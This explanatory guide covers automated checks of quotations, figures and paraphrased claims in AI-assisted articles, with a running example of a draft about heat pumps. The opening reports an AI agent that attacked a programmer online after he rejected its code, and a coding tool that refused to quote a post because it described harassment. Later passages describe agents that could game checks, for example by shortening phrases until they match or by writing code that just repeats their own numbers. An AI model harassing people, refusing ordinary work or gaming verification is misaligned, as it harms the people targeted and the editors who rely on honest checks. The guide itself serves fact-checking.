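An article can cite the right source but quote words that the source doesn't contain. On 13 February 2026, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a programmer who had blogged about an AI agent that attacked him online after he rejected its code. The article attributed sentences to his blog that he had never written. Ars Technica withdrew the article the same day, and two days later its editor confirmed in *Editor’s Note* (2026) that an AI tool had generated the quotations.

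Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reproduces a statement in which Benj Edwards, the reporter responsible, gave his account. He was ill with a fever and was adding material from the blog post to an existing draft. He tried to extract verbatim passages for his outline with an experimental tool based on Claude Code, but it refused because the post described harassment. He pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why, and got a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words. He then put the quotations into the article without checking them against the post.

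Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, guessed at a different cause. His site blocks AI agents, so he suspected that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made up something plausible. Edwards, who was there, is probably right about the cause, but comparing the quotations with the post would have exposed the fabricated ones either way. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* includes a second quotation, about human intent and machine output, that does not appear in the blog. A program could have searched for every quotation in well under a second, and the subject of the post would not have stopped it.

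*Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* found that more than half of the quotations Microsoft's Copilot attributed to research documents had altered wording or did not exist.

Language models can also look for misquotations, but they miss some. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, altered quotations in excerpts from US court briefs by replacing one or two words with synonyms. An agent running on GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found 71.7%, and an agent running on the small model Qwen3-8B found 31.0%. The agents had to find the court opinions themselves, and about a fifth of the opinions they retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, so missing text may explain some of the misses. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested citations that pointed to the wrong page of the right case.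 GPT-5 missed some that included quotations, and for 92% of these the quoted text was nowhere on the cited page, so a plain search of the page would have caught them.

### The search

With a stored copy of each source, the check takes five steps:

1. Extract every passage in quotation marks, and every block quotation, with the identifier beside it.
2. Normalise the quotation and the stored text, so that differences in typing don't count.
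3. Split the quotation at each ellipsis and each pair of square brackets.
4. Search the stored text for each part, starting where the previous match ended.
5. Report the quotation if any part is missing.

In the Dunmere draft, claim (c) quotes Joan Petrie as saying that the pumps "paid for themselves within a year". Step 1 extracts those six words and the identifier S2. They contain no ellipsis or brackets, so step 4 searches S2 for the whole phrase and doesn't find it. Petrie actually said, "The pumps paid off faster than we planned." Removing the quotation marks would not fix the claim, because she gave no period of time.

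Step 2 deals with differences like these:

| Difference | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Character forms | "é" as one character, or as "e" plus an accent | Convert both texts to one standard form |
| Quotation marks | Curly or straight | Make them all straight |
| Spaces | Line breaks and double spaces | Replace with a single space |
| Hyphenation | "instal-" at the end of a line, "lation" on the next | Delete hyphens between letters in both texts |
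| Capital letters | "The pumps" quoted as "the pumps" | Change both texts to lower case |

Normalising text too much can hide real errors. One standard form of Unicode normalisation separates the joined "fi" found in some PDFs, but it also turns 10² into 102. It is safer to use a narrower form and replace joined letters from a list. The search should also match only whole words, or the quotation "expected savings" will match a source that has "unexpected savings".

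The order of the parts matters because an ellipsis can rearrange a source. The household survey S3 reports satisfaction of "41% among tenants and 58% among homeowners". If the draft quoted "58% … among tenants", both parts would be in S3, but "among tenants" comes before "58%", so the search would fail, as it should. Checking the order doesn't catch every false quotation, however, and "41% … among homeowners" would pass because its parts are in the right order.

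Brackets leave a similar gap, because the writer supplies the words inside them and the program can't match those words to the source. "The pumps [never] paid off" passes the check against S2. The program should therefore list every quotation that contains brackets for a person to read.

A strict search also rejects some genuine quotations. In *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) used language models to write questions and answers about Canadian law, with quotations from the statutes. The model that wrote the answers often joined the opening words of a provision to one of its subparagraphs and left out the text between them. A search for the whole string would have classed these quotations as fabricated, so the program also accepted a quotation in fragments, provided every fragment appeared word for word in the statute.

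Xu and colleagues found a large difference when they applied the same test to a small model they had trained on this data. With the statute in the prompt, 68.9% of the model's quotations matched after the program had tidied the spaces, and 80.2% could be traced once the program allowed for formatting and joins. More than a third of the quotations that failed the strict match were therefore real text. In an article, it would be better to make the agent add the missing ellipsis than to accept the join, because readers can't otherwise see that text has been left out.

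### Short quotations and near matches

A match on one or two words proves little. The word "faster" is in S2, but probably in many other interviews too. A reasonable rule is to have a person check any part with fewer than four words, which would catch "41% … among homeowners". *OpenNovelty* (2026), which describes a system for judging how new a research paper's ideas are, sets its minimum at 20 characters.

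A check should match the whole quotation, even if it also sets a minimum length. In *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026), a study of biblical allusions in fiction, a program verified quotations from the King James Bible by searching for four-word fragments. If one matching fragment is enough, a long quotation with a changed word will pass because the words on either side of the change still match.

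Approximate matching has the same weakness. A common measure, which *OpenNovelty* applies to words, is

similarity = 2M/T

where M is the number of matching words and T is the total number of words in both texts. Suppose that S4, the guide to the grant, also contained the sentence "The grant does not cover the cost of a new boiler", and the draft quoted it as "The grant does cover the cost of a new boiler". The source has 11 words, the quotation has 10, and all 10 match in order. The similarity is 20/21, or about 0.95, although the quotation reverses the meaning.

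Published thresholds are much lower than that. *OpenNovelty* counts a quotation as verified if a score based on such matches exceeds 0.6, and the checker in *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) labels a quotation "exact" at a similarity of 0.8. A stricter threshold would help less than it seems, because the same change lowers the score less in a longer quotation. If a 50-word sentence loses its "not", the similarity is still 0.99.

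The second checker can also reject an exact quotation, because it compares the quotation with a whole passage, character by character. A 50-character quotation copied exactly from a 500-character passage scores at most 100/550, or 0.18, which the checker labels "inaccurate".

Approximate matching is more useful for explaining why a quotation failed than for deciding whether to accept it. *citefact*, a free tool that checks manuscripts against PDFs of their sources, treats a near match as an error and shows which words differ. It has a separate label for quotations it can't find at all. The lost "not" would be a near match, while Petrie's invented words would not be found. The tool also warns about long quotations with no citation nearby, and about quotations that are in the source but on a different page from the one cited.

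People make near-match errors too. Liu and colleagues found several in briefs from before 2022, such as "jurisdiction over all" where the court had written "jurisdiction of all". An editor can fix this kind of error in seconds if the checker reports the difference.

### Looking up the words before using them

A coding agent can run the search while it writes. Gaigalas set this up in March 2026 with the tool apysource and an instruction file that the agent reads before it starts work. The file asks for direct quotations in preference to paraphrases and sets out three commands:

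1. `locate` searches a page for the exact words. If they aren't there, the agent must not make the claim.
2. `add` registers the words, with the page's address and a label, in a file of sources.
3. `check` tests every registered quotation again. All of them must pass before the task is complete.

In Gaigalas's example, an agent documents a programming function from its page on MDN, a reference site for web developers. It first looks up "iterates the array in reverse order", finds the phrase and registers it. It then tries "returns the first matching element from the end of the array", which sounds right but isn't on the page, and the command returns an error. The agent searches for a shorter phrase, finds the page's wording and uses that. The agent therefore gets an error message for a false quotation, which it normally wouldn't get for a false sentence. The project's server also runs `check`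 whenever someone uploads a change, in case the agent skipped a step.

When an agent writes the article itself, it may include quotations that it never registered. The `check` command misses these because it tests the file of registered quotations, not the draft. A second program should extract the quotations from the draft and require each one to be in the file. The agent could also keep shortening a phrase until it matches, which is another reason for a minimum length.

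According to its documentation, *apysource* searches the whole page unless the user limits the search to a named section or a range of lines. Limiting the search is safer on pages that contain other people's words, such as readers' comments.

### Inserting the words from a pointer

A program can prevent misquotation by inserting the stored words of a passage wherever the model writes a pointer to it. Yeung's *Deterministic Quoting* describes a simple version for medical documents. A program divides the documents into passages of about a paragraph and gives each a unique reference. The model writes the matching reference beside each quotation. The program then discards any quoted text the model typed, looks up the reference and inserts the stored passage. If the reference doesn't exist, the quotation is invalid.

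For Petrie's interview, the agent might write {quote S2.14}, where 14 is a sentence number. The program would print "The pumps paid off faster than we planned", so the invented "within a year" could not appear inside the quotation marks. The agent could still choose an irrelevant sentence, or add "within a year" in its own words just after the quotation.

Yeung's test on 60 cases suggests that pointers don't make answers worse. The quoted material was relevant in 92% of cases, compared with 90% for an ordinary system. Hallucinations in the model's own prose fell from 12% to 2%, but that is a difference of about six cases, and the data are not public.

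Anthropic's *Citations* describes a similar feature in the Claude API. The software splits the supplied documents into sentences, the model outputs pointers to the sentences it cites, and the software replaces the pointers with the cited text. Anthropic guarantees that the pointers are valid, but the guarantee covers only the passages attached to an answer. A program still has to search the documents for any words the model puts in quotation marks in its own sentences. The feature also isn't available in Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, so its users would need to build the lookup separately.

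Pointing to whole sentences also preserves qualifiers. S4 reads "pays up to half of a household's installation costs", and a pointer to that sentence includes the "up to". But a writer often wants only a phrase, and a full sentence may not fit the grammar around it. For most articles, it is probably more practical to let the agent type short quotations and then search for them. Pointers are worth the trouble where exact wording matters most, as in legal or medical documents.

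### False quotations that pass

A successful search shows only that the words are in the stored text, not that the person quoted said them. Shambaugh's follow-up post reprints one of the false Ars Technica quotations to complain about it. If a source list included that post, the invented sentence would pass the check as his. Similarly, if the *Courier*'s reporter asked Petrie in an interview whether the scheme was a gamble, the draft could attribute "the scheme was a gamble" to her and still pass. Labelling the speakers in the stored text and searching only the words of the person quoted prevents this.

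A quotation can also mislead by starting too late or ending too early, even if every word matches the source. The draft could say that the grant pays "half of a household's installation costs", and the quotation would match S4. If Petrie had said "Nobody can claim the pumps were a mistake", the quotation "the pumps were a mistake" would match too. Printing the full source sentence beside each quotation makes such cuts easy for an editor to see. Matching the words doesn't show whether a quotation supports the sentence around it, so Xu and colleagues used a language model to judge a sample of their answers.

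An exact copy also repeats any error in the stored text, such as a "not" that a program dropped when extracting text from a PDF.

### True quotations that fail

Translated quotations fail the check because their words aren't in the source. If Petrie had given her interview in Welsh, no English quotation from it would match. The agent can register the original words beside the translation. The program can then search for the original, and someone who reads both languages can compare the two.

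Scanned pages cause failures because a program has to read the letters from an image and may mistake "modern" for "modem". The `citefact` report marks sources whose text came from a scan, so an editor knows to suspect the scanned text before the quotation. Anthropic's feature can't cite scans that have no extractable text. Page breaks cause a similar problem in any PDF, since a header or page number can land in the middle of a sentence. A program can remove repeated headers before it searches. For misread letters, it can use approximate matching to find the likely passage, but a person should then compare the quotation with the image of the page, because matching loose enough to allow misread letters would also accept a quotation that is missing the word "not".

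## Checking numbers against the passage or result they come from

The simplest way to check a number is to search for it in the cited source. This check wrongly passes the Dunmere draft's claim that 41% of homeowners were satisfied (d), because the figure does appear in S3, but for tenants.

In the research papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled by hand, the same search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Some of these numbers match by coincidence, because an experiment's result files can contain thousands of numbers. When the researchers added 7 to the last digit of real numbers from the papers, nearly nine in ten of the altered numbers still matched something in the files.

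Their deterministic checker therefore also compares the words around a number with the label on the stored result.

### Matching a number to a result

The checker starts with a paper and the folder of files the agent left. It treats a number as a claim if it has a decimal point, a percent sign or a scientific exponent, and at least two significant digits. It skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts, years and labels. A number's context is the surrounding 160 characters in prose, or the row label, column header and caption in a table.

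Only result files that a program wrote, such as logs and data tables, count as evidence. The agent's paper, notes and code don't count, because the agent can type a number there without running an experiment. This rule is easy to break by accident. During labelling, the researchers noticed that the checker was reading text copies of the papers as evidence, and they excluded those copies.

The checker records every number in the result files as an entry with its context, for example the column header and the first fields of its row. It ignores entries from bulk data, such as lists of more than 20 numbers, because summary results rarely come from there.

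A claim matches an entry if the entry rounds to the number printed in the paper:

|λu − v| ≤ ½ × 10^−d

Here v is the number in the paper, d is the number of decimal places in v, and u is the number in the file. The multiplier λ is normally 1, but for percentages the checker also tries 100, so 8.04% matches 0.0804.

The checker then scores how well the two contexts fit:

score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

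C is the set of content words around the claim, and E is the set of words in the entry's label and file path. The numerator is the number of words they share, and |C ∪ E| is the number of words in either. If the claim has four words, the entry has three and they share two, the score is 2/(√5 × √4), or about 0.45. Long, generic labels score lower because they add words the claim doesn't have. The claim's final score is that of its best matching entry.

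A claim can score well by chance, so the checker repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are copies of the claim with slightly different values. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593 in steps of 0.0002, leaving out the original. The checker counts the decoys that score at least as high as the real value, adds one, and divides by the number of decoys plus one. Its strict setting requires a result of 0.1 or less. With ten decoys, the real value must score higher than all of them, because even one decoy that matches or exceeds its score gives 2/11, or 0.18.

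| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Certified | The best score is at least 0.12, and the claim passes the decoy test. |
| Unattributed | The value matches an entry, but the claim fails one of those two tests. |
| Untraced | The value matches no entry. |

One claim in the sample gives an entropy of 0.8749 bits. Two entries match, and the better one is `half_chain_entropy_bits`, with a value of 0.87487. It scores 0.38 and no decoy scores as high, so the checker certifies the claim. Another claim gives a result of 0.1000 for an encoder. That value matches 24 entries, but the best is a configuration setting that scores 0.11, so the checker leaves the claim unattributed. The human labels agree with both verdicts.

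### How well the checker did

Two of the researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers without seeing the checker's verdicts. They set aside 45 as settings or extraction errors, which left 211 real claims. Of these, 158 were traceable. For 47 of the other 53, the value was in the agent's files but belonged to something else, and for 6 they found no source. The sample contained more certified claims than a typical paper would. After weighting to correct for this, misattributed numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones. One paper gave an error of 0.144 for a control condition, but the 0.1437 in the files came from a different version of the method.

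The strict checker certified 85 claims, and 78 of them (92%) were traceable. On papers drawn after the researchers had fixed the rules, it was right on 27 of 29. These figures may be slightly too high, because when one annotator relabelled 20 earlier claims, a quarter of the labels changed, all towards "wrong source". After weighting, the checker found only about a third of the traceable claims.

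The next table shows what each part of the checker contributes. The full checker appears to find about half of the traceable claims because the table's shares are unweighted. The last column gives the share of deliberately altered values that each rule accepted.

| Rule | Claims accepted | Traceable among them | Share of traceable claims found | Altered values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value appears anywhere | 208 | 158 (76%) | 100% | 87.4% |
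| The same, without bulk data | 206 | 158 (77%) | 100% | 71.7% |
| Context score, no decoys | 103 | 95 (92%) | 60% | 18.9% |
| Decoys, no minimum score | 120 | 104 (87%) | 66% | 3.8% |
| Context score and decoys | 85 | 78 (92%) | 49% | 1.3% |

Most of the separation between traceable and misattributed numbers comes from the context score. Adding the decoy test doesn't improve precision on the labelled claims, and it rejects some good ones. It does protect against values that are themselves wrong, which were rare in this sample but would matter if an agent invented its results. For an agent that mostly puts real numbers in the wrong place, the context score alone may be better.

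Alfaqeeh and colleagues also tried replacing the shared-word score with sentence embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers. When tuned to a similar precision, the embedding version found 21% of traceable claims, compared with 54% for the shared-word version. Labels in result files are terse, and the label for a standard deviation may differ from the label for a mean only by `std`, so matching exact words works better here than comparing overall meaning.

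### Why "not certified" does not mean false

Most of the claims the checker didn't certify were traceable, 57% in the later papers and 72% in the earlier ones after weighting. Deleting every uncertified number would therefore remove more traceable numbers than untraceable ones.

The researchers examined 37 traceable claims that the checker had missed. For 13 of them, it found the right entry but the context score was just too low, typically because the sentence reported several numbers and so contained many words unrelated to that entry. For 6, neighbouring values in a dense grid of similar results scored equally well. For the other 18, a different entry scored best, often a log line or an entry with a vague label. Looser settings found 51% to 55% of traceable claims in the later papers, at a precision of 88% to 89%, but accepted three to seven times as many altered values. A language model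 given the same evidence recovered more of the missed claims but also accepted more misattributed numbers.

Across 99 papers with 14,577 numbers, the share of numbers certified averaged 76% for GPT-6 Astra and 8% to 17% for seven of the nine agents. For every agent, at least 93% of the numbers matched something in the files, so most uncertified numbers failed because they weren't connected to the right result.

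Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute this gap to how traceable the agents' numbers are, because in their labelled sample the checker found about half of the traceable claims for GPT-5.6 Sol and about half for the other agents combined. Astra seems to be an exception. The checker certified 76% of its numbers at 92% precision, so it must have found at least 70% of the traceable ones. Astra's files probably have clearer labels, and saving results under descriptive names makes a paper much easier to check.

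### From result files to sentences and tables

In an ordinary article, the evidence is a sentence or a table cell in a stored source. Here the program has to treat whole numbers as claims, or it would skip the 312 heat pumps and the 640 survey replies. It also has to include numbers written as words, such as "a third".

The decoy test is much weaker in a short text. Suppose a program applies the strict rules to claim (d) and uses the whole sentence from S3 as the context. The claim's content words are "homeowners" and "satisfied". The words in S3 are "satisfaction", "tenants" and "homeowners", if the program ignores "stood" and treats "satisfied" and "satisfaction" as the same word. Both of the claim's words match, so the score is 2/(√3 × √2), or 0.82. None of the decoys, which run from 31% to 51%, is in S3, so the program would certify the false claim.

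Pairing each number with its own words gives a clearer result:

| Number in S3 | Its words | Score for "homeowners, satisfied" |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | satisfaction, tenants | 0.41 |
| 58% | satisfaction, homeowners | 1.00 |

The 41% still scores above the 0.12 threshold and above every decoy, but the 58% fits the claim better. So for short sources, the program should compare the claimed number's score with the scores of the other numbers in the text, and flag the claim if any of them is higher.

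Pairing words with numbers requires analyzing the sentence's grammar, because "satisfaction" belongs to both figures and "tenants" to only one. *CQE* (Almasian, Kazakova and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that uses a dictionary of units and a parser of word dependencies to extract the value, the unit, any rise or fall, and what the number measures. Tables are easier, since a checker can store each cell with its row label, column header and caption.

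Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, tested what language models get wrong when they take numbers from documents. They asked three models 540 questions about US company filings and checked separately whether each number was copied or calculated correctly and whether it referred to the right thing. These are four of the errors they found:

| What was wrong | Number the model gave | What the question asked for |
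|---|---|---|
| Entity and scope | 256 shares, held by one firm | The 2,854,645 shares held by the whole group |
| Concept | $4,892 million of long-term debt due within a year | All debt due within a year, $4,955 million |
| Period | $7,832 million, from a first-quarter report | The year-end figure, $9,227 million |
| Unit | $0.54 million | $542 |

The models copied or calculated the number correctly in 95% to 99% of the scored claims, but the number referred to the right thing in only 85% to 95%. Of the claims that failed any check, 68% to 82% had the right digits but referred to the wrong thing. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found the same pattern in research papers, a very different kind of source. However, Zhu and colleagues scored the answers against a key they had built in advance, which an editor checking a new article won't have.

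Their experience also shows that such a program can easily fail claims by mistake. In an early sample, 172 of 224 apparent failures were the scoring program's errors, such as misreading dates written as free text. After the researchers fixed these errors, the share of Claude Opus 5.5's claims that referred to the right thing rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although its answers hadn't changed. An expert who then reviewed a sample of the corrected program's results still judged about 20% of the failures on this test to be correct claims.

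One way to limit the damage is to separate wrong answers from those the check couldn't decide. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for answers to financial questions. A language model picks out the figures, their periods and their units, and supplies a quotation for each. Fixed rules discard any quotation that isn't in the evidence, then accept the answer, reject it only if there is a proven conflict, or abstain if evidence is missing.

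The system's accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the evidence. When companies had filed their figures as labelled data, it accepted 1 wrong answer in 596 decisions. On longer answers with several parts, 77% of those it accepted were right, and it rejected 65 of the 167 correct ones.

A missing number is stronger evidence of a fault when the source list is closed than when the number should be in an experiment's files, because the agent may have computed a value in the experiment without saving it. If the stored text of the cited source is complete and contains neither the number nor the figures needed to calculate it, the program can return the claim to the agent. If the number is there but the words around it don't fit the claim, a person should decide whether the source supports it.

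### Rounding, units and direction

The matching rule works for prose because its tolerance depends on the precision in the draft:

| Source | Draft | Difference | Allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57.6% | 58% | 0.4 | 0.5 | Match |
| 58% | 58.3% | 0.3 | 0.05 | No match |
| 2.449 | 2.5 | 0.051 | 0.05 | No match |

In the second row, the draft is more precise than its source. In the third, someone probably rounded twice, first to 2.45 and then to 2.5.

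Round numbers need a separate rule. "About 300 heat pumps" is a fair description of 312, but the usual tolerance for a whole number is only half a unit. Zhu and colleagues double the tolerance after a word such as "about", but that would still reject 300 if the program counts the final zeros as exact digits. A percentage margin works better. A 5% margin around 312 runs from about 296 to 328, so "about 300" passes, and the program can require the word "about". Phrases such as "more than 300" and "nearly 300" need a comparison instead of a margin, because the first is true of 312 and the second is false.

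Mistakes with units cause larger errors. The error categories in *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about company filings, include confusing millions with billions, and percentages with basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The program should read the unit from the source and convert both numbers to the same unit before comparing them, rather than try different scales until one fits. Zhu and colleagues' first test allows the numbers to differ by any power of 1,000, so $0.54 million matches $542, and only their separate test of units catches the error.

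The unit may also be far from the number, such as in a table's caption, or missing from the document entirely. US investment managers reported their holdings in thousands of dollars until 3 January 2023 and in dollars after that, so a figure's unit depends on the filing date. The source record should store the unit with each table cell.

A program that compares only the size of a change will accept "fell by 8%" for a rise of 8%. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, 20 of 350 statements about a change passed the test of digits and arithmetic but gave the wrong direction. All 20 failed the test of what the number referred to. Checking the direction with a short list of words for rises and falls would catch many such errors directly.

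### Dates and periods

A program should convert dates to a standard form before comparing them, so that "3 March 2026" matches "2026-03-03". It should report a date such as 03/04/2026, which could mean 3 April or 4 March, unless the source's date format is known. When a source says "last year", the program should count back from the source's publication date, not from the day of the check. The article's date can be less precise than the source's, but not more precise. A source that dates an event to 12 May 2024 supports "in 2024", but a source that gives only the year doesn't support "in May 2024".

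The program also has to check that the number covers the same period in the draft and the source. S1 reports 312 heat pumps fitted during 2024. If the draft said that Dunmere had 312 heat pumps by the end of 2024, the number and the year would both match, but the total would leave out any fitted earlier. Zhu and colleagues accept a period only if it is identical to the one in the question.

A figure's publication date doesn't establish the period it covers. The Dunmere survey came out in 2025, but the households may have replied in 2024. Two correct figures can also make a false comparison if they cover different years. Guan and colleagues describe an agent that compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024.

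Sometimes the number is right even though the cited evidence is from the wrong year. One model in the *NumTrace* tests cited Apple's fiscal 2024 proxy statement for a fiscal 2022 limit of 50%. The limit was the same in both years, so comparing the answer with the correct value would not have revealed the mistake.

### Figures the draft calculates

Some correct numbers appear in no source because the writer calculated them. S3 gives satisfaction as 58% among homeowners and 41% among tenants. A draft could correctly say that satisfaction was 17 percentage points higher among homeowners, or that it was 41% higher, since (58 − 41)/41 is 0.415. Searching S3 for each number would wrongly reject the 17. It would accept the 41% increase only because the tenants' satisfaction rate happens to be the same number.

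The agent should therefore record the calculation. The claim file can have one column for the formula and another for the source passage for each input. A program can then check the inputs, repeat the arithmetic and compare the result with the draft. If the draft said "17% higher", the formula for a percentage increase would give 41% and the claim would fail the check.

Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, built a similar check for research papers. Next to each number it writes or changes, the agent puts a tag that points to a "recipe", a few lines of code that calculate the value from the raw data. A program reruns the recipe and applies three rules:

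1. The result must round to the number in the text.
2. The recipe must read original data files that haven't changed since the session began. Notes don't count.
3. The recipe may not contain the printed number as a constant or do its own rounding.

In their example, the text gives an accuracy of 84.8% and the recipe returns 81.8421, so the program reports an error. The second and third rules stop the agent from writing a file or a line of code that just repeats its own number. A recipe can still calculate the wrong thing. For example, it could count all 14 data series when the sentence means the 12 distinct ones, and the number would pass. The agent must therefore also describe in words what the recipe computes, so a person can compare the description with the sentence.

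Without a recipe, a program has to guess the calculation. *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (Jo, Trummer and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that did this for 53 published articles, using their underlying data. The tool turned each sentence into many possible database queries and checked whether the most likely query's result rounded to the number in the text. It found errors in roughly a third of these human-written articles, but sometimes needed a user to choose the right query. Asking an agent for a recipe is simpler, because the agent made the calculation itself.

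Repeating the arithmetic catches only some errors. Guan and colleagues had a language model sort 190 wrong answers from financial agents by their first cause. Only two were errors of arithmetic, sign or accounting identity, and most of the others involved missing or wrong evidence. Nobody checked the model's sorting, so the exact split is uncertain. One answer gave a division's share of Caterpillar's revenue as 19.1%. The arithmetic was correct, but the agent had divided by the company's total revenue instead of the revenue of its reportable segments, which would have given 17.5%.

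### Binding each number to a record before display

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) presents a method for checking figures from a database just before a reader sees them. Solatorio developed it at the World Bank, whose chatbots and data services draw on official statistics. The data source sends each figure as a record with an identifier, the indicator, the country or other entity, the date, the value and the unit. The model must wrap every number it takes from the data in a tag with the record's identifier.

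The program that displays the text looks up the record and compares the values. A number that matches gets a verification mark, one that doesn't match gets a warning, and one without a tag gets no mark. The program ignores anything in the text that looks like a verification mark, so the model can't mark a number as verified by typing a tick.

Each record can come with its own rule for what counts as agreement:

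| Rule | What it accepts |
|---|---|
| Exact | Only the value in the record |
| Rounded | Values that agree after rounding to a set number of decimal places |
| Alias | Another way to write the scale, such as "K" for thousand |
| Tolerance | Values within a set margin, if the text includes a word such as "about" |

In one demonstration, the record for the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 was 5.69201612823412%, and the model wrote 5.69%. The program required an exact match, so it showed a warning, although most readers would consider the number correct. A rounding rule would suit that case better, but the published version is too loose because it rounds both numbers. If it rounds to whole numbers, a draft's 6.4% matches a record of 5.7%, since both become 6. It is safer to round only the record, to the draft's precision.

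The method would not catch the error in the Dunmere draft's satisfaction figure. Suppose record R1 holds 41% for satisfaction among tenants, and the agent writes "{R1: 41%} of homeowners were satisfied". The number gets a verification mark because it matches the record, and the program doesn't compare the record's other fields with the sentence. Solatorio promises only that the displayed number matches its record, and warns that readers may take the mark to mean more. Printing the group from the record with the number would prevent this error, and showing the whole record beside the sentence would make the error easy for an editor to see.

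Proof-Carrying Numbers also doesn't cover calculated figures yet, and it can't verify numbers the model leaves untagged. Solatorio proves that the program never marks a number that fails its rule, but gives no measurements of how reliably models use the tags. For an article, the check should treat an untagged number as an error, because a reader may not notice that a mark is missing. The World Bank's public *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* repository includes JavaScript and Python versions of the code.

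*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes similar records for research agents. If an agent reported a gain of 4.2 percentage points, that claim would have its own record, linked to the experiment's log. A reviewer could then list every claim that conflicts with the logs without reading the whole run.

Software can fill in the numbers so that the agent doesn't have to type them. *The TELOS Collaboration Approach to Reproducibility and Open Science* (2025) recommends that an analysis program save each result under a name and that the paper contain only that name. The typesetting software then inserts the value, so the text stays correct when the data change. PaperAnchor has a similar mode that fills in numbers from their recipes.

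In the Dunmere draft, the agent would write {satisfaction_tenants} and the program would print "41%". The agent could still put that name in a sentence about homeowners, but an editor could see the mismatch in the draft. A program could also find it by comparing the words in the name with those in the sentence.

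## Checking paraphrased claims, where exact matching stops

In the Dunmere example, the guide to the grant (S4) reads "The grant pays up to half of a household's installation costs", which becomes "The grant paid half of every household's costs" in the draft (e). A paraphrase doesn't have to match its source word for word, so a program that compares the two sentences can only measure how similar they are. The grant claim scores 12/19, or 0.63, on 2M/T, the word-matching measure for quotations. The sound claim that the town's electricity stayed on all through January (h) scores only 2/15, or 0.13, against its passage, "Dunmere had no power cuts in January". Any threshold that accepts the sound claim also accepts the faulty one.

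A measure that recognised synonyms would raise the score of the electricity claim, but the grant claim would still score well because it concerns the same grant, share and households. *Is this Citation on Point?* similarly notes that a legal case on the right topic may not support the argument it is cited for.

The draft changes S4 in four ways. Changing "pays" to "paid" does little harm. Dropping "installation" widens the claim to other costs, such as electricity. Dropping "up to" and adding "every" turn a maximum into an amount that everyone received. A program can list all four changes, but deciding which of them matter requires understanding the sentences.

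### Rules that narrow the question

A program can still apply five rules to a paraphrase:

1. The claim must come with a passage that appears in the stored text.
2. Every name and number in the claim must appear in the passage.
3. If the claim or the passage contains a negation, such as "no" or "never", the other must contain one too.
4. The claim must keep any limit in the passage, such as "up to", "some" or "may".
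5. The claim must not add a strong word that the passage lacks, such as "all", "every", "first" or "caused".

| Rule | Grant claim (e), faulty | Electricity claim (h), sound |
|---|---|---|
| Located passage | Pass | Pass |
| Names and numbers | Pass | Pass |
| Negations | Pass | Flag: "no" is missing |
| Limits | Flag: "up to" is missing | Pass |
| Strong words | Flag: "every" | Flag: "all" |

Each claim gets two flags, so the number of flags doesn't distinguish the claims. The flags are still useful because they narrow the editor's check to a few words. An editor who sees "every" and the missing "up to" beside S4 can settle the grant claim in seconds.

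Deterministic checks miss some faults. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series, a way to approximate a function, is a finite sum. The cited textbook defines it as an infinite sum, and a list of negations would probably not include "infinite". *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that argued that rock composition explained a seismic measurement, citing a paper that explained it by temperature. The numbers came from the source, so checking them would find no error, and a list of causal words wouldn't help because both explanations are causal.

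*When Citations Mislead?* (2026) presents 3,396 claims about court decisions, roughly three-quarters of which are faulty. Some of the faulty claims add a plausible detail that the decision omits, such as the judge's name or the length of a sentence, and the rule on names and numbers can catch those. Others state that the court declined to address a common defence, when the decision never mentions it. Someone has to read the whole decision to reject such a claim.

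### What a located passage proves

Requiring a passage for every claim is probably the most useful of the five rules, but a genuine passage often supports only part of a claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 clinical questions from four medical guidelines, with a quotation for each claim. A program checked that the quotations were in the guidelines, and a language model judged whether they supported the claims. These are the results for five of the models, as shares of all their claims:

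| Model | Verbatim quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always quoted accurately, but its quotations fully supported little more than a third of its claims. Zhang and colleagues searched the same sections of the guidelines and found better quotations for most of the other claims, which raised the share with full support to 85.1%. A check should therefore search the text around a quoted passage before marking a claim unsupported.

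The wording of the question also affects the score. On the same claims, Opus 5 scores 97.7% if partial support counts as a pass and 37.1% if it doesn't. The grant claim is a typical case of partial support, since the grant does pay towards households' costs according to S4. Zhang and colleagues had their judge label claims as fully supported, partially supported, unsupported or contradicted, which is more informative than a yes or no.

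### Lookup or reading

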